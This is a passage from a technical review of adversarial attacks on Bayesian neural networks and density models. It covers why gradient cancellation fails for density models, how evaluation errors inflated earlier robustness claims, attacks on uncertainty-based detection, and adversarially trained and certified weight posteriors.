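where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. On digits with Gaussian noise, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did little for fog or changed brightness, which shift the average pixel value. The new prior is still symmetric about a flat data surface, so by the mirror argument the gradients continue to cancel. Cancellation therefore doesn't require the wide, uninformative prior that Carbone and colleagues assume, and a narrower one limits the damage further from the surface.

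### Why the proof fails for density models

The published theorems cover classification and regression. There seems to be no published version for models that assign densities to inputs. The structure of the proof gives reasons to doubt that one would hold, but this has not been established.

A density model's loss is $-\log p(x)$. Unlike a classifier's loss, it has no minimum of zero that a perfect model reaches on all realistic data. Some realistic images are more probable than others, so a perfect model's loss varies along the surface, and step 1 of the proof fails. Step 2 then fails too, because the gradient can point along the surface as well as off it.

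That gradient is the negative of the score, and networks that have learned the same distribution accurately have nearly the same score. Their gradients therefore add up instead of cancelling, so averaging leaves most of the sensitivity in place, as it does in the linear flow that Pope and colleagues analysed.

The proof has a different problem off the surface. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) prove in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* that when data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, a flexible density can grow without limit everywhere on that surface while shrinking to zero elsewhere. The likelihood then has no maximum, so there is no fully trained network of the kind the theorem requires. According to *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), this affects likelihood-based models in general, including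 flows and VAEs.

A model can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods without learning the right distribution. In an example from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 30% of the data equal −1 and 70% equal 1. A model with a spike of probability density at each point can raise its likelihood without limit by narrowing the spikes, even if it assigns 80% probability to −1 and 20% to 1.

Off-surface gradients could still cancel in such a model without making it robust. Suppose each member's density forms a ridge along the surface, with a narrow Gaussian cross-section. Every member's slope is zero at the top, so the average is zero too. But a small step off the ridge lowers every member's log-density sharply, just as a step in a low-variance direction does in the linear flow. An attacker who starts slightly to one side of the top has a steep slope to follow, and averaging over members with the same ridge does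 not flatten it.

Adding noise to the training images, as state-of-the-art flows do, avoids infinite densities, but the theorem then no longer applies because the noisy data fill the whole space and no direction leads off their surface. A classifier with zero loss throughout a neighbourhood would be safe from small perturbations within it, but a density model lacks this protection because its density still varies there.

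The theorem would also not cover the attack that matters most for anomaly detection, because its guarantee applies only to points on the data surface. An attacker who wants a foreign image to pass as normal starts away from that surface and raises the image's likelihood step by step, so the gradients at real data points do not affect the attack's first steps.

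## Attack tests on Bayesian classifiers

Most direct tests of weight posteriors under attack used image classifiers, where successful attacks are easy to count because the predicted label is either right or wrong. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups reported that Bayesian classifiers withstood attacks or could detect them. Feng and colleagues re-examined the not-yet-refuted reports that had public code and traced the apparent robustness to errors in the tests. In their own experiments, Bayesian networks failed about as badly as ordinary ones.

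### Early reports of robustness

The first claims were that Bayesian averaging could help detect attacks. If an attacked image lies off the data manifold, the networks in the average should make conflicting predictions about it, and the system could then reject it. In 2017, Feinman and co-authors reported that this worked with Monte Carlo dropout, but Carlini and Wagner broke their scheme the same year. Rawat and co-authors reported good detection with four Bayesian methods, although they tested only FGSM on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. In a second 2018 paper, Smith and Gal ran a harder test, using FGSM and a many-step attack similar to PGD on a large cat-versus-dog classifier. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty could help detect the attacked images.

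Carbone and colleagues, who made the best-known claim about accuracy, trained Bayesian networks with HMC and variational inference on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They attacked 500 test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks used gradients averaged over 250 sampled networks, and PGD took 15 steps. For comparison, a random attack moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 without using gradients.

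| Images and inference | Accuracy, random attack (%) | Accuracy, FGSM (%) | Accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

The HMC network's accuracy was 97.0% under PGD, slightly above its accuracy of about 95% on ordinary test images, so PGD apparently did no harm. Random noise did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as support for their theory, because gradient attacks should fail when the gradients cancel. But a network is robust only if it withstands every perturbation within the limit. Under random noise the HMC network mislabelled 15% of the MNIST images, compared with 3% under PGD. PGD therefore missed a harmful perturbation on at least 12% of the images, and the true robust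 accuracy was at most 85%.

A second experiment covered more than 1,000 network designs. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones also changed their predictions less under FGSM, whereas ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. The trend was less clear for variational networks, and on Fashion-MNIST their robustness seemed to fall as accuracy rose. The HMC trend could arise because larger networks come closer to the theorem's limit, or merely because they give the attack less useful gradients.

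An attacker who cannot get a useful gradient can try random noise, but better gradient-free attacks query the network repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its loss. Carbone and colleagues listed such attacks among those they had not tried, and Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti wrote a paper in 2020 on gradient-free attacks against Bayesian networks. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported much higher robustness for Bayesian networks, but they computed their adversarial attacks on an ordinary network. Their result shows that those perturbations transferred poorly, but the Bayesian network may still have been vulnerable to perturbations computed on it directly.

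Some early results were less favourable. In 2021, Uchendu and co-authors claimed only marginal improvements from variational inference. In a doctoral thesis the same year, Blaas compared HMC with an ordinary network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and saw no difference in robustness.

### What went wrong in the tests

A classifier's last layer produces a score $s_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

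$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A Bayesian classifier must average probabilities, so it applies softmax within each member network. Standard attack software is written to take raw scores and applies softmax itself. As a result, softmax had been applied twice in every paper that Feng and colleagues examined. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23% and a probability of zero into 8.5%. The loss that the attack tries to raise can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity, so the attack has only a small gradient to follow.

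Two further errors affected the results of Carbone and colleagues and the follow-up paper by Bortolussi and colleagues. Their code attacked with the average of the members' loss gradients, which is weaker than attacking with the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Their networks also produced very large scores. In single-precision arithmetic, a class whose score is about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero, because $e^{-104}$ is smaller than any positive number the format can hold. The computed gradient is then also zero, even though the network may be easy to fool. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large share of the images.

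They removed the second softmax and attacked the averaged prediction. They also divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, which keeps the gradients usable without changing any member's ranking of the classes. They then tested the attacked images on the original, unscaled network.

| Inference | Attack | Reported accuracy (%) | Re-evaluated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0 | 11.62 |
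| HMC | PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Mean-field | FGSM | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Mean-field | PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% probably overstates the effect of the errors. The new test apparently allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel, three times the original limit, and PGD took 40 steps instead of 15. Fashion-MNIST gives a fairer comparison because both groups used a limit of 0.1. The reported accuracy for HMC under PGD on that dataset was 82.6%, while an HMC network that Feng and colleagues trained scored 6.73%. The networks differed, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the errors.

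Zhang and co-authors proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their code computed each attack gradient on a single randomly sampled network, so the gradient partly reflected peculiarities of that network that the average does not share. Their PGD step was also at least 10,000 times the perturbation limit, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its permitted range and the attack could not make fine adjustments. Feng and colleagues instead averaged 20 sampled networks and used steps of a tenth of the limit. At a limit of 0.16, accuracy fell from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD and from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM.

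Smith and Gal's detection result had different faults. Their network contained batch-normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using the current batch's statistics during training and should use fixed statistics afterwards. Smith and Gal had left these layers in training mode and evaluated clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, so the batch statistics could reveal the type of image. They had also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1 although the pixel scale went up to 255, which removed most of the picture. The network was very certain about these nearly identical images, so noise seemed easy to distinguish from an attack. After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images did no better than rejecting images at random. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

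### Four kinds of Bayesian network under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field inference and function-space variational inference. Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over weights by comparing the functions it produces with a prior over functions, and it gave some of the best uncertainty estimates of any approximate method at the time. The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. Each attack step used ten sampled networks, and the final prediction averaged the outputs of 100. The table gives percentage accuracy under 40-step PGD.

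| Images and limit per pixel | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field | Function-space | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 8.02 | 5.37 | 5.50 | 5.45 | 6.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.74 | 4.23 | 5.25 | 5.18 | not tested |

On clean MNIST images, the HMC network was 99.26% accurate and the ordinary network 99.34%. Under attack, every network did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The small differences between columns do not favour the Bayesian networks.

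Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian networks kept between 26% and 44% accuracy, compared with 24% for the ordinary one. This advantage disappeared under PGD, so a study that used only FGSM could have reported a misleading benefit from averaging.

The table uses the usual perturbation limits, which are large enough to break any undefended network completely. A modest advantage might show only at smaller limits, so Feng and colleagues repeated the tests over a range of limits. They again saw no clear advantage for the Bayesian networks. At small limits, robust accuracy varied a great deal with the random seed and the training settings, so comparing one Bayesian network with one ordinary network at these limits is weak evidence about which method is more robust.

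These results do not contradict the cancellation theorem, which Feng and colleagues accept in its infinite limit. A defender of the theory could also object that the HMC run was short. It used 10,000 training images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001 between samples. Each trajectory had a length of 0.02, compared with about 0.7 in the CIFAR-10 run by Izmailov and colleagues, so successive samples may have stayed close together. The paper's appendix also reports an accuracy of about 96% for this set-up, while the main results report 99.26%. Because their HMC networks had only about 100,000 weights, Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would be robust. The experiments refute the claim that the Bayesian networks people can train in practice are inherently robust, but they are weaker evidence about the exact posterior.

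### Rejecting attacked images by their uncertainty

A classifier that loses accuracy under attack could still be safe if it abstained when it was likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the system ranks images by uncertainty and rejects the most uncertain ones. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using the entropy of the averaged prediction as the measure of uncertainty. They saw no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty alone.

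Their summary measure is average selective accuracy, the accuracy on the images the system keeps, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If half the images are attacked and the classifier gets only the clean ones right, accuracy starts at 50%. It rises to 100% once a perfect detector has rejected the attacked half, but falls to zero if a completely fooled detector rejects the clean images first. Feng and colleagues give the range as 12.5 to 87.5, with 50 for random rejection.

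Those limits treat the curves as straight lines. After a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of the images, the accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ until $r$ reaches one half. At $r = 0.25$ that is 67%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. The exact limits are therefore

$$0.5 \pm 0.5\ln 2$$

or about 15.3 and 84.7. This matters for reading the results, because a score of 17 is closer to complete failure than it appears.

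The strongest attack in the study, PGD+, uses 40 steps to make the classifier wrong and then another 40 to lower its uncertainty, all within the same maximum distance from the original image.

| Images | Attack | HMC | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field | Function-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 86.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | PGD | 63.2 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 38.8 |
| MNIST | PGD+ | 60.2 | 27.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
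| Fashion-MNIST | PGD+ | 41.3 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD+ | not tested | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.1 |

The FGSM scores can exceed 84.7 because FGSM left some images correctly labelled. Detection worked against FGSM, which helps explain the early positive reports. FGSM takes one large step, which often ends in a region where the network's predictions are uncertain. PGD takes repeated steps that push the probability of the right label towards zero, so it tends to end in a region where the network is wrong with high confidence. It therefore fooled the methods that use less compute, although it did not target their uncertainty estimates.

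HMC kept much more of its ability to detect attacks than the methods that need less computation. On MNIST it scored 60 under PGD+, which is better than random rejection, while the others scored between 17 and 27. On Fashion-MNIST it fell to 41, so using its uncertainty was worse than rejecting images at random. Better inference may explain HMC's advantage over the other methods, but the HMC network was also less confident in general. Its log loss on clean MNIST images, averaged over rejection rates, was 0.20, compared with 0.02 or less for the others. Training on only 10,000 images may have contributed to that.

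In the same study, Feng and colleagues also attacked the detection of foreign images. A network trained on MNIST should be uncertain about pictures of clothing, and without an attack all four methods scored about 84. They then perturbed only the clothing pictures to lower the network's uncertainty about them. HMC's score fell to 47 and the others' to between 15 and 20. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, scores fell from around 80 to about 15. Under attack, the networks rejected nearly all the familiar images before any of the foreign ones.

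Tramèr showed in 2022 that a perfect detector of adversarial images would also yield a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts all clean images and rejects every misclassified image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a clean one. Given an image that an attacker has moved by up to $\epsilon/2$, one can search all points within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that point's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is among those points. Any point it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so its label must be right. The search would take far too much computation in practice, but the result means that a claim of strong detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of strong robustness.

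### Rules for a sound test

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they found into recommendations for anyone testing a Bayesian model:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the members' losses.
2. Check that the code applies softmax only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, but keep dropout and other random components switched on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack. They should never shrink to zero.
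5. Raise the perturbation limit until the model breaks. If it doesn't break, look for masked gradients, and attack a few fixed networks drawn from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.
7. Aim at whatever the system relies on. If it uses uncertainty to reject inputs, attack the uncertainty too.

Another useful check is to compare attacks with each other. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and both should do more than random noise of the same size. In the HMC result on MNIST by Carbone and colleagues, random noise did the most damage and PGD the least, so the published table already contained a sign that something was wrong.

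### Attacks on the whole prediction

PGD+ handles accuracy and uncertainty in separate stages. Arce and colleagues combined them in their 2025 study of evasion attacks. The attacker first chooses a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ for the prediction, with any centre and any spread, and then looks for the permitted input whose posterior predictive comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big)$$

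The gradient of this objective contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Estimating both from the same few sampled networks gives a biased estimate of the gradient, so the attack randomizes the number of samples in a way that removes the bias.

In one example, a small Bayesian network predicted the quality of a wine from its chemical measurements. The attacker wanted to double the predicted mean and quadruple the variance. A perturbation of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. The variance also rose considerably, so the badly wrong estimate had a larger error bar.

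Arce and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates of a variational network trained on MNIST digits. Such a network should be less certain about images of letters than about digits. A perturbation of length 0.5, or about 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly, made the network so uncertain about digits that its uncertainty was almost useless for telling them from letters. Making it confident about letters was harder, but perturbations of the same size still nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each.

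Their experiments with linear regression help explain when uncertainty is easy to manipulate. With 1,000 training examples and two independent features, the weights were well determined, and a perturbation of length 2 could not raise the predictive variance. When the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, a perturbation of the same length raised it. Strongly correlated features leave some combinations of weights poorly determined, and the attacker moves the input in a direction where the prediction depends on those combinations. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so images have many such directions.

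Limiting what attackers knew protected the models more in some tests than in others. In the wine example, attackers who had the network's training data but did not know its design did almost as well as attackers who knew everything. Those with only a third of the data did somewhat worse. In a linear regression where the attacker had different data and assumed a different prior, no attack on the model's uncertainty succeeded.

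Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, compared their proposed defences with an undefended variational network. With perturbations of length 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly, the undefended network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 96% to 32% under one step of PGD and to 6% under 50 steps. This agrees with the earlier re-evaluation and shows again that a one-step test can greatly overstate robustness.

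### Larger networks

Researchers have continued to claim that uncertainty exposes attacks. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that the accuracy of facial-attribute classifiers collapsed under FGSM, PGD and a related attack, while the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout rose sharply. The paper recommends using this uncertainty to flag suspicious inputs. In their standard form, however, all three attacks are designed only to change the predicted label. An attacker who knew that uncertainty was being monitored would try to suppress it, as PGD+ does.

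The word "adversarial" also covers images that nobody has perturbed. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an uncertainty-aware version on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. On two of these photographs, the ordinary network was 87% and 95% confident in a wrong answer, while the uncertainty-aware version was 33% and 4% confident. This shows better behaviour on difficult photographs but does not test resistance to an attacker who can adapt. The method also predicts sets of classes instead of averaging over weights.

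Attacks can lower uncertainty in large networks as well as small ones. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applied three strong attacks to CLIP, allowing each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Accuracy and uncertainty both fell on most of the 16 datasets. CLIP has a single weight setting, so the result does not measure the effect of averaging over weights.

In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layer of a pre-trained vision transformer with two mean-field Bayesian layers and averaged 50 samples. One version also limited how strongly these layers could amplify a change in their input. They tested the models on two medical and two industrial image datasets, with FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on a separate ResNet. They report no gain in accuracy under attack over the ordinary transformer.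 Limiting the amplification barely changed accuracy but made the uncertainty more consistent between training runs.

This is weak evidence for or against Bayesian averaging in large networks. Transfer attacks from a different architecture are much milder than attacks on the model itself. As with any last-layer posterior, all members also share the features that the attack changes. Their predicted probabilities differed so little that Schäfer and colleagues plotted the spread in thousandths.

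### What carries over to generative models

The rules for testing classifiers also apply to density models, with small changes. The attacker should follow the gradient of the logarithm of the averaged density, or of the score that penalises disagreement if the system uses one. Numerical failure is an even greater danger than in classifiers, because double-precision arithmetic cannot hold a positive number below about $e^{-745}$ and image densities can be around $e^{-3000}$. The whole computation has to stay in logarithms, since code that averages such densities directly gets exactly zero and no usable gradient, which would make the model appear perfectly robust.

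Of the attacks on classifiers, the attack on foreign images is the most similar to fooling an anomaly detector, because in both cases the attacker changes an unfamiliar image until the system accepts it. The classifier should in one respect be harder to fool. Its averaged prediction has low entropy only if most members confidently choose the same class, whereas an averaged density is high as soon as one member assigns a high density. The attacks on mean-field and dropout networks still succeeded, so a single perturbation could make most members agree. Requiring agreement among the members of a Bayesian flow may therefore give less protection than one would expect from the formula for WAIC, at least with approximations to the posterior that take little compute. The higher scores for HMC are a reason to test better posteriors too.

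The accuracy figures for classifiers do not apply to generative models. Even an accurate density model can assign much lower likelihood to an input after a small change in a low-variance direction, so a test has to distinguish this correct drop from errors in the model. The failure of Bayesian classifiers doesn't prove that Bayesian flows or diffusion models fail in the same way, because classifiers and generative models combine their ensemble members differently.

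A sound attack test takes far more computation on a diffusion model than on a classifier. For a classifier, an attack with 40 steps and ten sampled networks requires 400 gradient evaluations per image. If a diffusion model needs 100 network evaluations to compute one density, the same attack requires at least 40,000 network evaluations, and the attacker must also backpropagate through the whole density computation. Researchers will be tempted to use fewer steps or fewer sampled networks, but these shortcuts made Bayesian classifiers look more robust than they were.

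## Adding adversarial training or certification to a weight posterior

Plain posteriors offer little protection against strong attacks, so several groups have built the attack into training. The standard defence for a single network is adversarial training, which Madry and co-authors put into its usual form in 2017. At each step, the training algorithm attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly:

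$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The robustness of an adversarially trained Bayesian network may come entirely from the adversarial training. To attribute any of it to the posterior, researchers need to compare the network with a well-tuned single network given the same adversarial training, and ideally also with an ensemble of such networks.

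### Adv-BNN and its re-evaluation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, fitted a mean-field Gaussian $q$ to attacked images by maximising

$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, \theta)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

This is the usual variational objective, except that it replaces each training image with the nearby point where the networks perform worst on average. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 weakens the prior's influence.

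On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.035 per pixel, Liu and colleagues reported 45.4% accuracy under PGD for an adversarially trained Bayesian network, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.01, the figures were 39.3% and 23.0%. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary undefended network.

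The attack in these tests used the gradient of one newly sampled network at each step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) instead averaged the gradient over many sampled networks and retuned the ordinary adversarial training. *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* (Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with averaged gradients and replaced the mean-field posterior with a repulsive ensemble. It also added a training penalty on any change in how much the members disagree between a clean image and its attacked version. The table gives percentage accuracy on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images.

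| Defence | Attack gradient | Clean | Limit 0.035 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | one network | 63.2 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training, retuned | one network | 53.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Adv-BNN | one sample per step | 59.9 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| Adv-BNN, Zimmermann's test | averaged | 59.9 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, Doan and colleagues' test | averaged | 59.9 | 31.4 | 9.1 |
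| Repulsive ensemble | averaged | 63.6 | 36.6 | 19.4 |
| Repulsive ensemble with penalty | averaged | 64.3 | 48.2 | 27.3 |

Against the stronger attack, Adv-BNN was no more robust than the retuned single network. It was six points more accurate on clean images, but the original baseline was more accurate still and only slightly less robust. Adv-BNN may therefore just make a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zimmermann also trained Adv-BNN on averaged attacks, it led with 31.2% and 13.4% at the two limits, though the choice of settings could explain that lead. On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues measured 37.7% for Adv-BNN and 31.1% for adversarial training at 0.035, but at 0.07 Adv-BNN fell behind, with 8.1% against 10.3%.

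The last two rows help separate the effects of the posterior and the penalty. At a limit of 0.035, moving from a mean-field posterior to a repulsive ensemble added 5 points, and the penalty added another 12. Most of the gain therefore came from the penalty, which is not part of ordinary Bayesian inference. Even the 5 points could come from having several networks rather than from a better posterior, because the main comparison lacks an ensemble of separately trained adversarial networks.

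The gain may also be smaller than reported. When Doan and colleagues attacked individual members with perturbations of up to 0.015, the attacked member's accuracy fell to 0%, while other members classified the same images well. A single adversarially trained network keeps 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that limit. The ensemble's robustness thus depended on its members failing on different perturbations, and testing this requires an attack that is good at finding one perturbation to fool them all. The study's attack followed the mean of the members' loss gradients, which Feng and colleagues consider weaker than attacking the averaged prediction. A gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a stronger gradient attack.

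The theorem behind the paper's title doesn't justify the penalty either. It bounds the difference between the error rates on clean and attacked images by

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{A - \lambda B}\big]$$

where $A$ measures how well the predictions on the two images match, $B \ge 0$ is the quantity that the penalty reduces, and $\lambda \ge 0$. The bound is tightest at $\lambda = 0$, where $B$ drops out.

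### A likelihood for the worst case

PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so training against it gives no guarantee. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, built a worst-case bound into the likelihood instead. In its simplest form, their robust likelihood is

$$p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x, \theta) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, \theta) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x', \theta)$$

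They used $\lambda = 0.25$, so the worst case had three-quarters of the weight. The worst-case likelihood is not strictly a probability distribution over labels, because its values need not sum to 1. If a two-class network's probability for the first class ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 near $x$, the minimum probabilities for the two classes are 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 0.7. The resulting posterior is better described as a Gibbs posterior with a robust loss.

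Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so Wicker and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the activation function have midpoints $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then $2x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.7 and 1.3. At the last layer, combining the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others gives a lower bound on the correct class's probability. The bound is differentiable, so HMC and variational inference can use it during training.

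Interval bounds always contain the true range of outputs, but they can be wider than necessary. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it lets the two units vary independently. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit with linear functions of the input, which preserves such links between units. This makes the bounds more accurate but takes more computation.

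Wicker and colleagues certify an averaged prediction by bounding each sampled network's output separately and averaging the bounds. If the correct class still scores highest under the averaged bounds, no perturbation within the size limit can change the label. This guarantee covers a fixed set of sampled networks, but it holds only with high probability if the system samples new ones for every prediction.

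| Images | Network | Limit per pixel | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one hidden layer, 512 units | 0.1 | 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | one hidden layer, 512 units | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | two convolutional and two dense layers | 1/255 | 50% |

With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy was zero on MNIST. Training on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD to about 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero. Zero certified accuracy doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose. Training on the bounds also favours networks for which the bounds are tight.

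These results show that the robust likelihood works, but they don't isolate the effect of the posterior. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wicker and colleagues highlight results from SWAG, a Gaussian fitted to the weights that ordinary training passes through. They describe its 50% on CIFAR-10 as comparable to the best single-network results.

### Two ways for a posterior to be safe

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two quantities for a region $T$ of inputs and a set $S$ of acceptable outputs. The first, probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole region:

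$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big(f_\theta(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T\big)$$

The second, decision robustness, requires the averaged prediction to lead to an acceptable decision everywhere in $T$.

A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ and a safe averaged decision do not imply each other. If 90% of networks give the correct class a probability of 51% and the rest assign 100% to the wrong class, $P_{\text{safe}}$ can be 0.9, but the averaged probability of the correct class is only 46%. The two networks from the cancellation argument, $4x_1 + 10x_2$ and $4x_1 - 10x_2$, show the reverse case at the point $(1,0)$. An attacker who can change $x_2$ by up to 0.5 can make each network misclassify the point, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. However, the averaged probability never drops below 63%, so the decision is safe.

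The available bounds cannot certify that safe decision. They take the worst case for each network separately, which is 27% for both, so the average is also 27%. This is equivalent to letting the attacker use a different perturbation against each network, so the bounds miss the main way averaging is supposed to help.

To cover a continuous posterior, Wicker and colleagues draw weight settings, put a box around each one, and propagate the ranges of weights and inputs through the network together. For instance, multiplying a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 by an input between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a product between 1.71 and 2.31, the smallest and largest products of the endpoints. If every output in the resulting range is acceptable, the whole box is safe, and its posterior probability counts towards a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. For decisions, they weight each box's worst prediction by the box's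 probability and assume the worst about the rest of the posterior.

Wicker and colleagues ran their largest test on a benchmark for avoiding mid-air collisions, where forty variational networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, output recommended turns for an aircraft. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million small regions, with half-widths between 0.016 and 0.05 on the networks' input scales. They report certifying 74.0% of the regions as safe, with $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98, and 20.6% as unsafe, with $P_{\text{safe}}$ below 0.05. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not certifiably robust.

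They also report results for variational image classifiers trained with the robust likelihood:

- **MNIST:** For a network with 128 hidden units, the average lower bound on the correct class's probability stayed above 50% up to a limit of 0.075 per pixel. For pictures of clothing, they certified that no change of up to 0.06 could make the network confident. At 0.10 they could guarantee nothing.
- **Traffic signs:** For a convolutional network with 471,000 weights and two classes of sign, they certified 53.8% of 250 images at a limit of 2/255. The network was only 72% accurate. Without robust training, accuracy rose to 98%, but they could not certify a single image.

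The figures for variational posteriors are hard to reconcile with the published method. In the collision test, each calculation used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. Each range contains at most 98.76% of one weight's probability. For 1,000 independent weights, a box contains at most $0.9876^{1000}$ of the probability, or about four millionths, and these networks have around 5,000 parameters, according to the paper. Five such boxes cannot contain 98% of the posterior, so either the calculation differed from the published formula or the certificates don't cover the full posterior. The same objection applies to both image classifiers. HMC avoids it because it treats the posterior as a finite set of sampled networks and needs no boxes, but its guarantee covers only those networks.

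### Averaging over the attacker

Worst-case training assumes that the attacker always finds the most damaging perturbation. In their October 2025 framework, Arce and colleagues instead treat the attacked input $x'$ as random and average over it:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, \theta)}\big[p(y \mid x', \theta)\big]$$

The distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ describes what the attacker might do. It could be PGD with added noise, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network trained to generate attacks. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the distribution always returns the worst perturbation, the prior is flat, and a single weight setting replaces the posterior.

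*Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018), an earlier attempt at a random attacker, alternately sampled network weights and attacked datasets. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution can produce both sampling rules, because the rule for weights favours low loss while the rule for attacks favours high loss. The sampler therefore has no valid posterior to converge to.

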